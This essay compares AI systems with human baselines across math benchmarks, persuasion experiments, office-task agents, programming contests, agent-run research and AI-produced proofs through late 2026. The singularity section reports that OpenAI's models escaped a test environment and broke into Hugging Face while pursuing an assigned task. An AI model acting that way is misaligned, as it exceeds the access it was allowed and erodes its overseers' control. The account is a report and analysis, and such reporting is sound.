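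*How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 contest at MIT in which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured both kinds of score. About forty exceptional mathematics students and specialists formed eight teams. Each team had four and a half hours to work on 23 problems from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, and could search the internet but not use generative AI. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the leading AI on FrontierMath, attempted the same problems.

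| Contestant | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| Average team | 19% |
| o4-mini | 22% |
| Best team | 26% |
| All eight teams pooled | 35% |

The pooled score counts a problem as solved if any team solved it. The AI beat the average team but scored one problem below the best team and three below the pooled score.

None of these human scores is clearly the right one. The average team probably did worse than a well-chosen team would have, because no team had specialists in all four of the advanced subjects. The pooled score favors the humans, because it gives them up to eight attempts at each problem and the AI only one. When Epoch adjusted the results to match the difficulty of the full benchmark, the average rose to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. Epoch doubted this adjustment because the same method predicted 37% for o4-mini, which had scored 19% on the full benchmark.

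More attempts help AI too. In a later experiment, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times. A single run solved 29% of the problems, but 46% were solved in at least one run. A fair comparison would pool attempts for both humans and AI, or for neither.

On some tests, the best people get perfect scores, so even a more capable AI can only tie with them. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, 7 of the 666 contestants had perfect scores. An AI with a perfect score would have beaten the other 659 but only tied with those 7.

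### The best individual

Epoch AI's *AI in math* puts GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, ahead on mathematics benchmarks. Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the strongest systems. Probably no living mathematician could match that score across so many subjects. But specialists wrote the problems and their solutions, so at least one person could already solve each problem. Astra would beat any individual in an overall comparison, but in a task-by-task comparison it could at best tie with the specialists who wrote the problems, though it would be much faster.

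Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the software around the model. The test consists of small games whose rules players must work out as they play. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other companies' models. People can complete all of the games, so even the higher score shows only that Astra can match them.

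AI has more room to surpass the best human at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, researched them in advance and could win cash prizes.

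Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, the debaters shifted opinion by an average of 8.3 points and AI shifted it by 13.9. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. When they returned, they averaged 9.7 points. The best individual estimate for any of the 275 human persuaders in these experiments was 9.9 points, four points below the AI.

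Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote about 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Whether AI has passed the best human at persuasion therefore depends on whether those limits apply, and an election campaign would have no reason to impose them.

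In the last experiment, AI and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, three times the fundraisers' 7 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. By then, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers could contact again.

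These results don't show that AI is more persuasive than every human. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

On a simple calculation, the AI would also miss the margin over the best human that the AI Futures Project requires, which is twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. The fundraisers shifted political opinions by 6.9 points on average. If they stand in for the median professional, and the best human's score is 9.9, the gap is 3 points. The AI would then need to reach 15.9 points, and it reached 13.9. The project measures gaps in standard deviations rather than points, which might give a different answer.

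AI systems are much weaker at office work. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested AI agents on 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim, for example, the agent must find the right amount among messy receipts, notice an email that arrives partway through and changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. It scored 54.8% with partial credit, so it often did most of the work but got something wrong.

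The researchers accepted a task only after two people had completed it. These people were trained annotators rather than the world's best office workers, so agents that fail such tasks are missing a bar much lower than the best human. Agents usually managed individual steps but lost track of instructions, guessed instead of asking, and didn't check their work. These weaknesses affect many kinds of work. The results predate Astra, and newer models may do considerably better.

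### Teams

AI has beaten the best human team in at least one major contest. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students had five hours to solve 12 programming problems. The best team solved 11, and OpenAI's models solved all 12.

The contest is a good test because it has a real best team and the contestants prepare for years. But three students are a very small organisation, and they have to share one computer, while OpenAI's models faced no comparable limit. The contest also provides clearly stated problems whose solutions a computer can check, whereas much of the work in a research laboratory is deciding which problem to solve and whether the answer is good enough.

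In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI, one by seven researchers and the other by four. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running AI models, and further computing for experiments. Researchers from the original teams then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, one of the agents' papers scored 2 and the other 1.

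The agents needed almost no help with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the eleven collaborators who had made predictions, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents' judgment was much worse. Their initial ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but they abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, inconclusive tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats rather than rethinking the research. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

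These are failures of what Kokotajlo and Lifland call research taste. They fit the order of milestones in *AI 2027*, where AI masters coding before it can do a researcher's whole job. An AI that can't match seven researchers on their own question is also a long way from passing Altman's test, which is to outdo OpenAI's research team.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues describe the work as unambiguously poor, and repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. The human teams worked for months rather than the agents' six days, but more time might not have helped the agents much, since both had hours left when they first declared their work finished.

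### Tens of thousands of experts

No test has compared AI with the expert collective in the DeepMind report. The best-known measure of AI's progress on long tasks comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. In May 2026 it put this "time horizon" at at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks were too short to measure anything longer reliably.

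A time horizon of 16 hours means the AI has an even chance of finishing a job that takes one person two working days. It doesn't show that the AI can outperform people at the job, let alone a group of them working together. A group of 20,000 experts, each working 2,000 hours a year, would put in 400 million hours over ten years, which is 25 million times METR's 16 hours.

Even a time horizon of 400 million hours wouldn't show whether an AI system could beat a group of people. That is 200,000 working years, far longer than anyone could work, so one person working that long would be a strange baseline. It would also be a poor substitute for a group, whose members can check one another's work.

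The November 2026 version of the DeepMind report lists several of the year's achievements in mathematics and programming. Genewein and colleagues treat them as examples of what today's AI can do at great expense, and still describe human-level AGI as a future development. They conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a run that costs $5 million today would cost about $5,000 in five years, so $5 million would buy about a thousand such runs. Many more organisations could then afford large collectives of AI.

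### Results that no human had reached

Altman's test of September 2025 was whether AI could make a discovery that humans couldn't make on their own. The strongest candidates are in mathematics, where a program can check a proof. Most rely on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can verify each step.

The first result to attract wide attention concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must always stay smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that it does not have to stay smooth. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the company used as many as 10,000 AI agents at once, over about 88 hours, and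 millions of dollars' worth of computing.

OpenAI's proof lets an outside force act on the fluid, which the official problem statement allows. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, announced on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the institute won't consider awarding the prize until a solution has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the money.

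In October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code and its paper don't match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, so the result probably stands. OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians have been studying a different proof from the one the computer checked.

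On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of math results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, or roughly eleven for each group of results. Nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, so they didn't need thousands of agents working together.

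Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that one of these results, an advance on the Riemann hypothesis, would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal". That compares the model with the best young mathematicians in the world, since at most four people receive the medal every four years. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* also reports that more than two dozen Fields medalists signed an open letter warning that the AI companies' rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. OpenAI had checked many, but not all, of the proofs in Lean, and the rest may contain mistakes.

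Several further claims followed, and by late November some had much stronger support than others.

| Result | AI's part | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | Swarm of OpenAI agents | Checked in Lean; Clay's review continues |
| 722 manuscripts | Mostly one agent and one prompt | Many checked in Lean, some not |
| Yang–Mills theory, existence | OpenAI model | Five outside physicists accept the Lean version; OpenAI has not published the written proof |
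| Riemann hypothesis | Claude, working with a mathematician | Lean experts certify it; nobody has read it all |
| Navier–Stokes, no outside force | Helped two mathematicians | Outsiders cannot check it fully without a missing data file |

OpenAI's model proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. That is half of another Clay problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban's work in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s".

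If Witten is right, people could have proved this result on their own, so it doesn't pass Altman's test. It does pass an easier test, which is to do something no human had done. The same is true of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Mathematicians all over the world had decades to find a proof, so this is the closest thing to a contest between AI and everyone combined, although most people never worked on the problem.

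### Mathematicians who use AI

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis involved a good deal of human judgment. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code is valid and proves the right statement. Dozens of people had compiled it, and several independent programs had checked it. As of 22 November, the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

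Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work toward a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps and, he wrote, "far outpaced me". He admitted that his own summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. This is close to Schmidt's idea of a superintelligence that proves something no human can understand. But mathematicians have had the proof for only a few days and may come to understand it.

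Thousands of OpenAI's agents tried and failed to solve the Riemann hypothesis in September, when the company set them to work on all six unsolved Clay problems. A mathematician working with Claude later solved it. OpenAI's definition of superintelligence requires AI to beat the smartest humans even when those humans have AI, so its September system fell short on this problem.

This comparison was poorly controlled. Alpöge's proof came more than ten weeks after OpenAI's attempt began, and Claude may simply have been better at mathematics by then. To find out how much Alpöge contributed, someone would have to give the same version of Claude the problem without him. In most experiments, a person and an AI working together do worse than the better of them working alone, but few of the participants knew as much about their task as Alpöge did about his.

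The Navier–Stokes problem also produced something like a race between AI-assisted humans and AI agents. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex to work on closely related questions for almost a year. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), they had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI launched its agents on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay problems, and had its proof four days later.

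The agents won easily on speed, but they may have had a head start, because a rumour that a problem has been solved tells others that it is worth attempting. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from the drafts that he and Alpöge kept in Codex. OpenAI at first said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts couldn't have influenced the system. In November the pair claimed a stronger result, a proof that works without an outside force. If it holds up, the assisted humans will have gone further than the agents, though they took longer.

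Such comparisons will get harder because unassisted mathematicians are becoming less common. Epoch AI found that 25% of the mathematics preprints posted in August 2026 acknowledged some use of AI, up from 4% in April. In 6% of them, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

### Claims that AI has already passed a bar

In June 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that, in "some big sense", ChatGPT was "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived". He explained that hundreds of millions of people relied on it every day (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025), so a small improvement could do a great deal of good and a small flaw a great deal of harm.

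This claim can be true only if the baseline is one person and the measure is total influence across all of ChatGPT's conversations. It is plausible on that basis, but Google's search engine would have met the same standard years earlier. As a claim about intelligence, it would have required ChatGPT to beat the best human at each task. In that year's FrontierMath contest, OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't beat the best team of students and specialists in its strongest subject.

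In the same post, Altman forecast that systems able to "figure out novel insights" would arrive in 2026. That forecast has held up well, at least in mathematics. The only human baseline it needs is the requirement that nobody had the insight before.

He made a bolder claim on a podcast in July 2026: "We are now, like, in the singularity". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Musk also wrote that we are in the singularity, but in July he told The Economist that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He evidently doesn't think the singularity requires AI to beat everyone combined.

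Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed with Altman. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports Jackson's argument that in a singularity, AI would set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The models that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. This is a fair point about control, but an AI that could outperform every human at every task would be superintelligent by most definitions, even if it did only what people asked.

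Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, use the writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 definition of the singularity, in which machines exceed human intelligence and begin to improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer predict or control what happens. They argue that today's models can't learn while they run, and that making a better one takes another round of training, which people have to start. They also deny that AI and human intelligence lie on a single scale on which one could overtake the other.

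The objection about the ladder counts against claims that AI is smarter overall, but much less against task-by-task comparisons, which need only a separate ranking for each task, such as persuasion or programming. The point about learning is also weaker than it looks, because an AI could cause rapid improvement by designing its successors without changing itself. Genewein and colleagues think AI is plausibly already improving the data used to train later models, though they say the automation of AI research has only just begun.

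Vinge's singularity would require AI to do the work of a leading company's research team with little help from people. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested that summer couldn't produce one acceptable paper. OpenAI's unreleased models may have been better, but the company's July disclosure was about hacking rather than research.

Altman may have meant something less demanding. In June 2025 he had described a "gentle singularity" in which AI gradually takes on more abilities while daily life continues much as before. If any noticeable progress counts as part of that process, he can say it has begun even if AI has not passed any of the bars.
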